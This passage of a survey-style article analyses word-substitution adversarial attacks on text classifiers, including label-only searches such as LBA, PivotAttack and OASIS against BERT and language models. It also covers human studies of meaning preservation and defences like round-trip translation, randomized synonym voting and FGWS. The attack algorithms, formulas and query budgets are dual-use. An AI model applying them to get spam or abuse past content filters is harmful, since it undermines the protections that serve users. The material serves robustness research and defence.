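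TextHoaxer treats the altered text as a set of movements in word-vector space, one from each original word to its substitute. It looks for movements that score well on three terms, which reward similarity between the whole texts, keep each substitute close to its original word, and limit the number of words changed. To improve the score, the attack estimates a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.

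LeapAttack, also from 2022, uses gradients too. It moves the text closer to the boundary, estimates a gradient by averaging over random trials, and looks for words that lie in the gradient's direction. Words occupy only scattered points in the vector space, so the attack can follow that direction only roughly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HQA-Attack*, argue that inaccurate gradient estimates waste queries. Their attack takes its direction from sentence similarity, which the attacker can compute without querying the victim. It first restores words one at a time, recomputing the similarity after each restoration, until no further word can return. For each word still changed, it then does the following:

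1. Draw five random synonyms and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Call its vector $\bar v$ and the text's similarity $\bar s$.
2. Draw five synonyms of that word, with vectors $v_j$, and compute the similarity $s_j$ of the text with each.
3. Average the steps towards them, counting a step backwards if it lowers similarity:

$$u = \sum_j \alpha_j (v_j - \bar v), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar s}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar s|}.$$

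4. Choose the substitute that lies most nearly in direction $u$ and keeps the label wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 need no queries. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on AG News, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 15.8% for TextHoaxer and 17.8% for HLA.

Most of the reduction in changed words comes from restoring original words. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the random start changed 31.0% of the words, and the full attack reduced this to 3.3%. Removing the directed search raised the final figure to 3.9%, while removing the restoring step raised it to 17.2%. The directed search mainly improves the choice of substitutes for the few words that remain changed.

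Liu and colleagues also tried HQA-Attack on the language services of Google and Alibaba, using 100 short film reviews and 350 queries per review. It changed almost the same share of words as TextHoaxer, about 7.1% on Google and 6.2% on Alibaba, but its texts were about five percentage points more similar to the originals.

### LBA

HLA, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack all improve an altered text step by step. Guo and colleagues, who published LBA in July 2026, object that such searches settle one position at a time and never revisit some combinations of positions. LBA uses the same random start and restoring step, but then samples from many combinations.

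Its method comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too large to list. The sampler proposes a small change to the current sample and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the new sample compares with the old one. It sometimes accepts a worse sample, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

LBA proposes a change by picking one of the positions altered at the start and inserting a random synonym. If $x^*$ is the current text and $x'$ the candidate, the acceptance rate is

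$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x').$$

LBA accepts the candidate if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number between 0 and a set limit $\beta$. It queries the classifier only after accepting a candidate, so rejected candidates use no queries. An accepted candidate becomes the current text even if the classifier labels it correctly, but LBA separately stores the best adversarial example found so far. When a candidate fools the classifier, LBA also tries to restore more of the original words.

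The target function $\pi$ has two parts. $A$ estimates how likely a change at the chosen position is to flip the label. The program counts the flips $f(j)$ associated with each position $j$ and sets

$$A(x') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}.$$

Each additional recorded flip multiplies $A$ by about 2.7 relative to the other positions, so the search soon concentrates on the words that matter.

$Q$ measures the quality of the text:

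$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P.$$

Here $S$ is similarity to the original, and $C$ is the reduction in the number of changed words since the start. $G$ is 1 if the candidate has no more grammatical errors than the current text and 0 otherwise. $P$ depends on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under the language model GPT-2.

For example, suppose the candidate changes a position with one fewer recorded flip than the position changed last, and quality rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The flip difference multiplies the ratio by $e^{-1} = 0.37$, and the rise in quality multiplies it by 1.1. Ignoring $g$, the acceptance rate is about 0.40.

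The factor $g$ is meant to steer the search towards texts closer in meaning to the original. But if the two halves of its printed formula correspond in order, $g$ contributes $e^{S(x^*) - S(x')}$ to the ratio, which slightly penalises a more similar candidate. The printed perplexity term has a similar problem, because it has a positive weight but rises as the text becomes less fluent. The program may differ from these formulas.

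Guo and colleagues compared the quality part of $\pi$ alone with both parts together on short film reviews. With only the quality part, 21.8% of accepted candidates flipped the label, and the attack changed 16.6% of the words. With both parts, 28.8% flipped the label, and the attack changed 14.0% of the words. Learning from earlier flips therefore helps, although more than two thirds of the accepted candidates still didn't flip the label.

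### Success with few queries

Guo and colleagues took 500 texts from each of four datasets and counted every query, including those in the random start. They gave all the label-only attacks the same starting procedure, so these attacks have the same success rate and differ only in how well they repair the text. These are the results against BERT on single-sentence film reviews of about 20 words:

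| Query budget | Success, TextFooler | Success, label-only attacks | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, HLA | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.69% | 90.66% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.87% | 93.57% | 13.9% | 27.2% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.24% | 94.61% | 14.9% | 24.1% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

With a budget of 50 queries, attacks that see only the label succeed more often than TextFooler, which also sees the classifier's scores. TextFooler uses about 21 queries to rank words, and the remaining 29 may not be enough to test all the candidates for even one word. The random start needs only one query per swap, so it can replace every word in the review within the budget.

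The random start also lacks TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, so the 90.66% includes heavily altered reviews. HLA left almost a third of the words changed at this budget. LBA's achievement is to repair these texts quickly, leaving about three changed words per review after 50 queries.

On short reviews, that advantage shrinks as the budget grows. At 150 queries, the texts produced by LBA and HQA-Attack were equally similar to the originals, scoring 0.874 on a scale where 1 means identical. The lead seemed to last longer on IMDB's long reviews, where LBA had changed 3.7% of words after 1,000 queries and HQA-Attack 10.1%. But Liu and colleagues had reported 3.6% for HQA-Attack against BERT on the same dataset and budget. The two groups may have used different copies of BERT or different reviews, so LBA's lead on long texts needs an independent test.

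Guo and colleagues chose the weights in $Q$ by comparing results on BERT and the short reviews, which could make LBA look better in that setting. The effect seems limited, because even with the worst weights they tried, LBA changed 15.5% of the words with 100 queries, compared with 16.2% for HQA-Attack.

Changing only a few words doesn't guarantee that the text will still make sense. In one restaurant review, LBA fooled Llama 2 by replacing "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks", and "prompt" with "expeditious". When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label short reviews altered by LBA, it gave the original label to 66.2%, compared with 91.5% before the attack, and their volunteers did only slightly better. On the longer IMDB reviews, the figure fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%.

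### Language models as victims

LBA's tests also covered generative language models, which the researchers prompted to return a label. They used only the smallest budgets, 50 queries for short film reviews and 200 for Yelp business reviews:

| Victim | Success, short reviews | Words changed by LBA | Success, Yelp | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.58% | 14.9% | 63.11% | 12.9% |
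| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.61% | 11.4% | 74.69% | 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.68% | 19.8% | 50.74% | 22.3% |

The model reported as GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and required the most changes. On Yelp, LBA changed more than a fifth of the words, and HQA-Attack changed 31.4%. Against BERT, at the smallest Yelp budget, also 200 queries, the same starting procedure of random synonym swaps succeeded on 97.13% of reviews. The language models therefore resisted these swaps better than BERT on the longer texts, but they were still far from safe.

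Guo and colleagues identify the model in the third row as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", but "tts" normally denotes text-to-speech, which would be an odd choice for classification, so it is unclear exactly which model the row describes. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and the GPT-4o family from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

### Starting from the original text

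A search that begins with random damage has to spend queries repairing it. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, published in March, instead start from the unaltered text and look for a small set of words that holds the label in place. They call it the pivot set. For a set $S$, they define

$$p_S = \Pr[f(z) = f(x)],$$

where $z$ is a version of the text that keeps the words in $S$ and randomly disturbs the others. If $p_S$ is high, the words in $S$ are usually enough to preserve the label. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the attack first picks "great" and then adds "character", which brings $p_S$ above the required 0.85.

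The program first masks random words in a few copies of the text and stops if the label seems too stable. Otherwise, it looks for the set of words to replace. This search is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to try next. Each candidate set is a machine, and each try uses one query. The program uses more queries on the sets that still seem promising, and this stage may take up to 80% of the budget. It then replaces the words in the chosen set with synonyms.

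The reasoning has a gap, because words sufficient to hold a label may not be necessary for it. If "dull" and "predictable" can each keep a review negative, replacing only "dull" will not flip it. The statistical guarantee is also very weak at the settings Liang and colleagues use. They require only 15% confidence that $p_S$ reaches its threshold, and they allow the chosen set to fall 0.9 short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1.

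Searching for the pivot set still helps somewhat. Against an older recurrent network on short film reviews, PivotAttack had a success rate of 50.6% with 100 queries, compared with 46.0% when it chose the pivot set at random. On Yelp, the rates were 16.8% and 13.7%.

With the same budget against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of short reviews and HLA on 36.6%. Against Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, PivotAttack succeeded on 44.1%, which fell to 32.1% after Qwen2.5 was trained on the task. The highest reported success rate against Qwen2.5 was 93.5%, on Yahoo questions in ten topics. That result is less impressive because the untrained model had classified only 23.7% of those questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to overturn.

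### Running several attacks in turn

Different searches fail on different texts, so an attacker can try another method when the first fails. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) chooses a sequence of three attacks in advance and uses it on every text. Together, the attacks can make at most 1,000 queries. Each starts from the original text, can change at most 10% of the words, and must keep sentence similarity at 0.9 or above.

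The researchers chose the sequence of attacks by testing candidates on 100 short film reviews with their own copy of BERT, looking for high success and few changed words. They settled on HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard finds important words with a separate model, and TextHacker learns which positions matter from the outcomes of its earlier changes. Neither is especially strong alone, but they improve the sequence if they succeed where HQA-Attack fails.

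Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three. Chen and colleagues considered it impractical to test them all, so they used a genetic search to choose one. With 30 candidates over ten generations, that search could take about as many evaluations as testing every sequence.

OASIS succeeded on 42.0% of SST-2 sentences and 64.2% of Yelp reviews against the version of Qwen2.5 trained for each task. The best single attack reached 37.5% and 61.3%. On Yahoo, OASIS reached 56.5%, only 0.7 points above the best single attack's 55.8%.

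One comparison casts some doubt on these numbers. Because the sequence of the three individually best attacks starts with HQA-Attack, it should succeed at least about as often as HQA-Attack alone. On Yahoo, however, its success rate was only 49.5%, more than six points below HQA-Attack's. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Why the newest results don't form a ranking

LBA, PivotAttack and OASIS have not faced one another in a common test, and their rules differ too much to compare the headline figures:

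| | LBA | PivotAttack | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget in the main test | 50 to 1,000, depending on dataset | 100 | 1,000 |
| Limit on changed words | No fixed limit | Tightens to 10% as queries run out | 10% |
| Language models attacked | Llama 2, Vicuna, "GPT-4o" | Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |

LeapAttack's success rate depends heavily on the rules of the test. Against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries, it succeeded on 93.57% of reviews in Guo and colleagues' test, changing 17.0% of the words, or three to four words in a 20-word review. In Liang and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 37.6% and changed 5.0% of the words, or about one word. Much of the gap is probably because it is easier to change the classifier's label with several swaps than with one.

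The results in PivotAttack and OASIS are harder to reconcile, although Xiao and Liang worked on both. In the PivotAttack test, TextHoaxer succeeded on 42.5% of SST-2 sentences against untrained Qwen2.5 with 100 queries. In the OASIS test, it succeeded on only 11.6% with 1,000 queries. The similarity limit of 0.9 could explain part of the drop, since swapping one word can change a short sentence considerably.

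The two papers also report opposite results from training Qwen2.5 on Yelp reviews. In the PivotAttack test, training reduced the attack's success rate from 16.1% to 3.9%, but in the OASIS test the rate rose from 40.1% to 64.2%. The attacks and budgets differ, so both results could be right, but an operator can't infer from them that training a language model on the task will make it harder to fool.

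## What human readers make of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues printed a random sample of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT. Some of BERT's new labels are plainly wrong, while others are fair because the swaps changed the meaning of the text. In one review, "passable date film" became "presentable date film" and BERT switched from negative to positive, though few readers would notice a difference. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals" and BERT switched from positive to negative, as many readers would.

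Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, and that people still give the altered texts the right label. Only two people took part in their human evaluation, according to a later survey of such claims.

### Meaning, grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack preserve the meaning of the texts they alter. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful adversarial examples and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum average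 of 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

Readers' judgments of the altered texts depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

Using an automatic grammar checker, Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. They also showed workers one-sentence film reviews, some original and some altered by TextFooler, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers picked 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

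They then tightened TextFooler's limits until raters mostly agreed that the substitutions preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9. (Jin and colleagues give the starting value as 0.7.) They also raised the minimum similarity between whole texts to 0.98, measured with a different sentence encoder, and made the grammar checker reject any swap that introduced an error.

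| | IMDB | Yelp | Single-sentence film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, tighter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, tighter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The word-similarity limit reduced attack success the most. Without it, attack success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence limit and 15.0% without the grammar check.

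A strict similarity threshold also rejects good swaps, so some of the lost successes were valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, having found that raters accepted some swaps with much lower similarity scores. The figures under the stricter threshold therefore show how well a very cautious attacker would do.

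TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues kept the thresholds but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### How many attacks preserve the meaning?

Hauser and colleagues had people rate whether single word swaps made by TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE preserved meaning. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 pairs shown in a short stretch of text. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

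Most attacks swap several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap is acceptable. Let $v$ be the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that swap $i$ words. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i.$$

With $v = 0.24$, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. The average chance across the attacks collected for the paper is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which is the basis for its headline claim that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve meaning.

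The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with many changes. But it could also be too low, because some texts are probably easier to reword than others and acceptable swaps may therefore cluster in them. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, TextFooler's share of acceptable texts could be closer to 24% than to 4%, though most of its texts would still fail this standard.

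Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the source of the bad swaps. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the text uses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another. Of 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in AG News items, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym for a wrong one. The exact split is uncertain because Chiang and Lee identified the senses with a program, and such programs make mistakes.

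Word vectors and masked language models did no better. On average, only about one of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors was a WordNet synonym in any of the word's senses. WordNet doesn't list every usable near-synonym, but many of the rest were unrelated words.

### A changed meaning and an unchanged label

Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. An altered review can lose its point about the acting and still be plainly negative, so a classifier that labels it positive has made a real error. To count such errors, researchers have to ask people to label the altered texts.

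In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied how people perceive texts altered by nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers, using 378 participants and over 3,000 texts. Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews in random order, never both versions of the same review. They labelled each review positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

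Participants gave the right label to 88.78% of the originals and to 71.86% of the altered texts. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

Guessing between two labels would be right 50% of the time, so readers could learn almost nothing reliable about the original sentiment from BAE's texts. For TextFooler, the gap to the originals was not statistically significant. Yet when participants compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 out of 4. Hauser and colleagues' severe estimate for TextFooler could therefore be right even if most of its adversarial examples are real classifier errors.

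Dyrmishi and colleagues say that participants would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so not all of this is due to the attacks. Suppose that readers are right with probability $a$ about whatever a text now says, and that a share $q$ of the altered texts has truly switched sentiment. The share of answers that match the original label is then

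$$h = (1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{a-h}{2a-1}.$$

With $a = 0.888$, this gives $q \approx 22\%$ over all nine attacks, 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. The same answers would also be consistent with no text switching sentiment but 44% becoming so muddled that readers had to guess. Probably some texts switched sentiment and others became muddled.

The participants read only sentiment texts of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced the sample across shares of changed words up to 40%, so it doesn't match the mix of texts an attacker would produce. Within the sample, they found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often readers gave the right label. A low share of changed words may therefore be weak evidence that a text kept its original label, though most attack papers present it as a sign of quality.

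### Does an attacker need natural prose?

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals, close to what Morris and colleagues found three years earlier. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that these attacks are impractical where people read the output. Their example is an altered fake news story about a "Donald Hobo", which might pass a detector but would convince nobody.

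Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether the changes need to go unnoticed, since someone who only wants to get spam or abuse past a filter doesn't need natural prose. Their Advbench collection, which *Q-FAKER* (2025) also uses, tests attacks on disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information instead of film reviews. Morris and colleagues concede a similar case, in which people who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and don't mind, as long as they can still read it.

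This reply works for awkward texts but not for texts that have lost their message. An insult in clumsy English is still insulting, but one that has become a compliment is no use to the attacker, and the filter is right to let it through. How awkward a text can be and still serve the attacker depends on its purpose. A phishing email has to look genuine, while a spam message may only need a readable link. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the criteria depend on the threat, and ask researchers to state which system they have in mind.

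An attacker who doesn't care about style might misspell words instead of replacing them with synonyms, since misspellings are easier and readers can usually decipher them. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym attacks implausible for spammers and social media users, who would need inside knowledge of the model or unrestricted access to its predictions. The objection about access has weakened since 2020, because label-only attacks can now succeed within 50 queries. Synonyms also have some advantage over misspellings, many of which a spelling checker can undo.

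### Ten volunteers and a missing control

Guo and colleagues ran a small test of LBA, their label-only attack, with human readers. They took 50 original texts from each of two datasets, altered each text with five attacks on BERT, and asked ten volunteers to label the altered texts. Each attack could query BERT up to 100 times per short film review and 700 times per IMDB review.

| Attack | Original label given, short reviews | Original label given, IMDB |
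|---|---|---|
| HLA | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 88.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 90.6% |

Guo and colleagues take LBA's lead as confirmation that it fools the victim while preserving the meaning. On the short reviews, it leads LeapAttack by 2.9 points, or about one and a half reviews out of 50. HLA's poor result on IMDB is less likely to be due to chance. HLA changed about 20% of the words in its IMDB texts, compared with 4% for LBA.

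The larger problem is that Guo and colleagues report no human accuracy on the unaltered texts. Single sentences from film reviews can be ambiguous, and without a baseline nobody can tell how many of the wrong answers the attacks caused. The formula above shows how much depends on the missing number:

| If volunteers labelled the originals with accuracy | Sentiment switched, LBA | Sentiment switched, HLA |
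|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | 24% |
| 85% | 21% | 32% |
| 95% | 27% | 36% |

The volunteers' accuracy on the original short reviews would have to be about 70% to support the claim that LBA left their sentiment intact. That seems unlikely, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants reached 88.78% on a mixture that included reviews from the same source, and GPT-4o reached 91.5% on the originals in Guo and colleagues' own automatic test. If the volunteers' accuracy was 88.78%, about 24% of LBA's short reviews would have switched sentiment. If the 50 texts are typical, LBA's reported success rate of 93.6% would then fall to about 71%, which is still high. On IMDB, the 90.6% agreement suggests that few reviews changed sentiment, unless the volunteers were almost perfect on the originals.

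A proper control would give the same 50 originals to other volunteers, so that nobody sees two versions of one text. Using fresh reviews instead would be less fair, because the attacked reviews are all ones BERT had labelled correctly and may be easier than average.

### What a rewriter can repair

These findings affect how to interpret any test of rewriting. If an attack changes "beautifully" to "terribly", a faithful paraphrase will keep the criticism, and a good classifier will call the review negative. The test will count this as a failure of the rewriter because the answer doesn't match the original review's label. So even a perfectly faithful rewriter followed by a perfect classifier would restore only a share $1-q$ of the original labels. On the rough estimates above, that limit is 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE, so a lower recovery rate against BAE doesn't necessarily mean that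 the rewriter handles BAE's swaps badly.

Word substitutions can change a text's correct label even under common limits on the attacker. Li and colleagues set their caps on synonyms and changed words at the point where loosening them further helped the attacks little, without asking readers whether the original labels still applied. Researchers could have people label the altered texts first and leave out those whose label has changed.

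A rewriter may be able to repair a text that the swaps have only made odd. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and a paraphraser could plausibly return to "great" or "excellent" without knowing the original. Many attack words are similarly odd. In Hauser and colleagues' AG News attacks, TextFooler's substitutes had a median of 18 occurrences in the classifier's training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced. A rewriter that prefers common wording would tend to remove such substitutes.

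A rewriter can also exceed the ceiling by changing the meaning of the text. Gupta and colleagues trained theirs to remove the attacker's changes, "instead of just preserving the meaning". If it learns to turn "terribly" back into "beautifully", it will recover the original label, which counts as a success. But it would make the same change to an unaltered review whose writer meant "terribly". This would show up in the results only as a drop in clean accuracy, and only if the test set contains such reviews.

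## Tests that rewrite adversarial texts found earlier

A static test rewords texts that already fool the unprotected classifier, but almost any change to the system makes it classify some of them correctly. When Si and colleagues retrained BERT with only the random seed changed, it was right on 45% of the altered SST-2 sentences and 77% of the altered IMDB reviews. A rewriter has to do better than that while leaving ordinary texts alone, and researchers can check the second requirement only by running ordinary texts through it.

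### Through another language and back

Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested round-trip translation, which translates a text into another language and then back into English. They ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and two that can change individual letters, on a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They then used translation models to translate each adversarial text into Spanish, German and French separately, and each translation back into English.

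On average across the six attacks, more than 66% of the adversarial texts lost their effect after translation through at least one of the three languages. In one example, TextFooler changed "Exceptionally well acted" to "Exceptionally opportune acted", which switched BERT's label from positive to negative. After translation the phrase read "exceptionally timely performed", and BERT labeled the review positive again, even though the translation had replaced "opportune" with another odd word instead of restoring "well".

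After translation, BAE's texts were the most likely to still fool the classifier and TextFooler's the least likely. Readers' answers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suggest that more of BAE's texts had lost their original sentiment. Translation can't restore that sentiment, which may explain the difference.

The 66% figure is evidence that the texts are fragile, but an operator couldn't count on achieving it. Suppose the operator translates a review in three ways and gets "positive" once and "negative" twice. Bhandari and Chen could count the one success because they knew that the text was adversarial and what its label had been, but the operator knows neither. If there are only two labels, the operator could change the label whenever any translation changes it, but this would also change the labels of some ordinary reviews. If each language changed the answer on 5% of ordinary reviews,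 independently of the others, the rule would change $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, of their labels.

A later table in the paper shows the effect of a single language on ordinary TextFooler, listing 50.6% for Spanish, 52.0% for German and 50.8% for French. The table doesn't explain these percentages, but they are almost certainly the shares of texts that still fool BERT after translation, because Bhandari and Chen treat higher numbers as better for the attacker. If so, translation with one language stops about 49% of TextFooler's texts from fooling BERT.

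This fits the earlier result. If the three languages broke texts independently, $1 - 0.51^3$, or 87%, of the texts would be broken by at least one language. The translations probably tend to break the same texts, which would lower that share. TextFooler's share should still be above the 66% average, because its texts were the least robust of the six.

A majority vote over the three translations might not help. Under the same assumption of independence, the share of texts that at least two languages break is

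$$3 \times 0.49^2 \times 0.51 + 0.49^3 \approx 48\%,$$

which is no better than using one language.

Repairing about half of the texts is close to what Si and colleagues achieved on similar sentences by changing the seed. Bhandari and Chen report no results for ordinary reviews, so we can't tell from their test how many correct labels would become wrong after translation. They call round-trip translation an effective defence against current attacks that takes few resources, but they also built an attack whose texts still fool the classifier after translation.

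### Random synonyms and a vote

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested the idea that the word swaps in an adversarial text depend on one another, so disturbing some of them may undo the attack. They used TextFooler to attack 1,000 AG News items that a convolutional network had labelled correctly, then replaced random words in both the original and the altered items with a marker for an unknown word.

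Wang and colleagues hid 40% of the words at random, without using any record of which ones TextFooler had changed. The network still labelled more than 90% of the ordinary items correctly, and it recovered the correct label for 50% of the adversarial ones. Apparently the ordinary items still contained enough evidence of their topic, while many of the adversarial items depended on a particular combination of words.

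Hiding words also removes information that the classifier needs. When Wang and colleagues replaced random words with synonyms instead, accuracy on the adversarial items rose further and accuracy on the ordinary ones stayed high. Their defence, Randomized Substitution and Vote, uses this kind of replacement many times over:

1. Set aside the most common words in the training data (the top 2% on AG News). Replacing words like "a" and "the" does not weaken the attack and makes ordinary texts harder to classify.
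2. Pick words at random from the rest, at a rate of 60% for short texts and 80% for IMDB reviews. Replace each with a random synonym from WordNet or from the counter-fitted word vectors.
3. Do this 25 times, starting from the incoming text each time, to get 25 versions $x_1, \dots, x_{25}$.
4. Classify every version, add up the scores for each label, and choose the label with the highest total:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{25} f_c(x_i).$$

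The scores in this sum are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them into confidences that add up to one. The program also classifies the incoming text unmodified and flags it as adversarial if that label differs from the voted one. The flag may be useful to an operator, but the program returns the voted label either way.

Voting matters because a random synonym can itself cause a misclassification. Accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial texts was lowest with a single version, rose as Wang and colleagues added more, and levelled off at about ten. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, had earlier used random synonyms without a vote, but they also trained the classifier on texts altered in the same way.

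In the static test, five attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91.9% to an average of 14.6%, and Randomized Substitution and Vote raised it to 88.7%. Accuracy with the defence varied little between attacks, from 87.8% for the genetic attack to 89.9% for HLA, the label-only attack. Clean accuracy with the defence was 92.1%, slightly higher than without it.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

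A defence can also choose which words to replace. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that attacks remove with the words that they put in. They attacked RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, and counted how often each word occurred in its training data. On IMDB, a typical word that PWWS removed had occurred about 990 times, and a typical substitute about 80 times. (These figures convert the paper's averages of logarithms back into counts.)

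Most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself, so almost any program that swaps in synonyms will make a text's vocabulary rarer. When Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms, the typical substitute was even rarer than those the attacks chose, with about 30 occurrences. The rarity of the attacks' substitutes therefore doesn't show that attacks look for rare words.

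Their defence, FGWS, reverses this tendency. For each word rarer than a set threshold, it collects the word's WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. It then replaces the word with the most frequent of these candidates, if that candidate is more frequent than the word itself. FGWS is a fixed rewriter, since it always produces the same output for the same text.

FGWS can also flag a text as adversarial. If $x$ is the incoming text, $x'$ the rewritten one and $y$ the label that the classifier gives to $x$, it raises the flag when

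$$f_y(x) - f_y(x') > \gamma.$$

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the ordinary texts in a validation set. They chose the frequency threshold by testing different values against a simple attack from earlier work.

In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which made RoBERTa classify the sentence as negative with 56.3% confidence. Both substitutes were rare, so FGWS replaced them with the most frequent candidates, which happened to be "smart" and "sweet". This restored the original sentence and RoBERTa's original confidence.

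On IMDB, FGWS raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4% on texts altered by PWWS and from 47.7% to 80.6% on texts altered by the genetic attack. It did less well on the short sentences of SST-2, where accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 40.8% to 61.7%.

As a control, Mozes and colleagues ran FGWS on ordinary texts, which lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. As a second control, they built a simpler rewriter that replaces only words missing from the classifier's training data and chooses a related word at random, regardless of frequency. Against the genetic attack on a convolutional network trained on IMDB, the simpler rewriter raised accuracy from 10.7% to 21.3%, while FGWS raised it to 68.5%. Choosing frequent words therefore seems to help, although FGWS may also have done better because it can replace more words.

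An attacker could try to get around FGWS by using only substitutes as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction weakened the attacks considerably because it left fewer candidates.

### Learning which words to repair

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, which learns to repair texts instead of following a rule. It uses two models built on BERT. The first predicts which words an attacker has changed, and the second estimates the original words from the surrounding text. DISP learns to handle misspellings as well as swapped words, so it covers more kinds of attack than FGWS.

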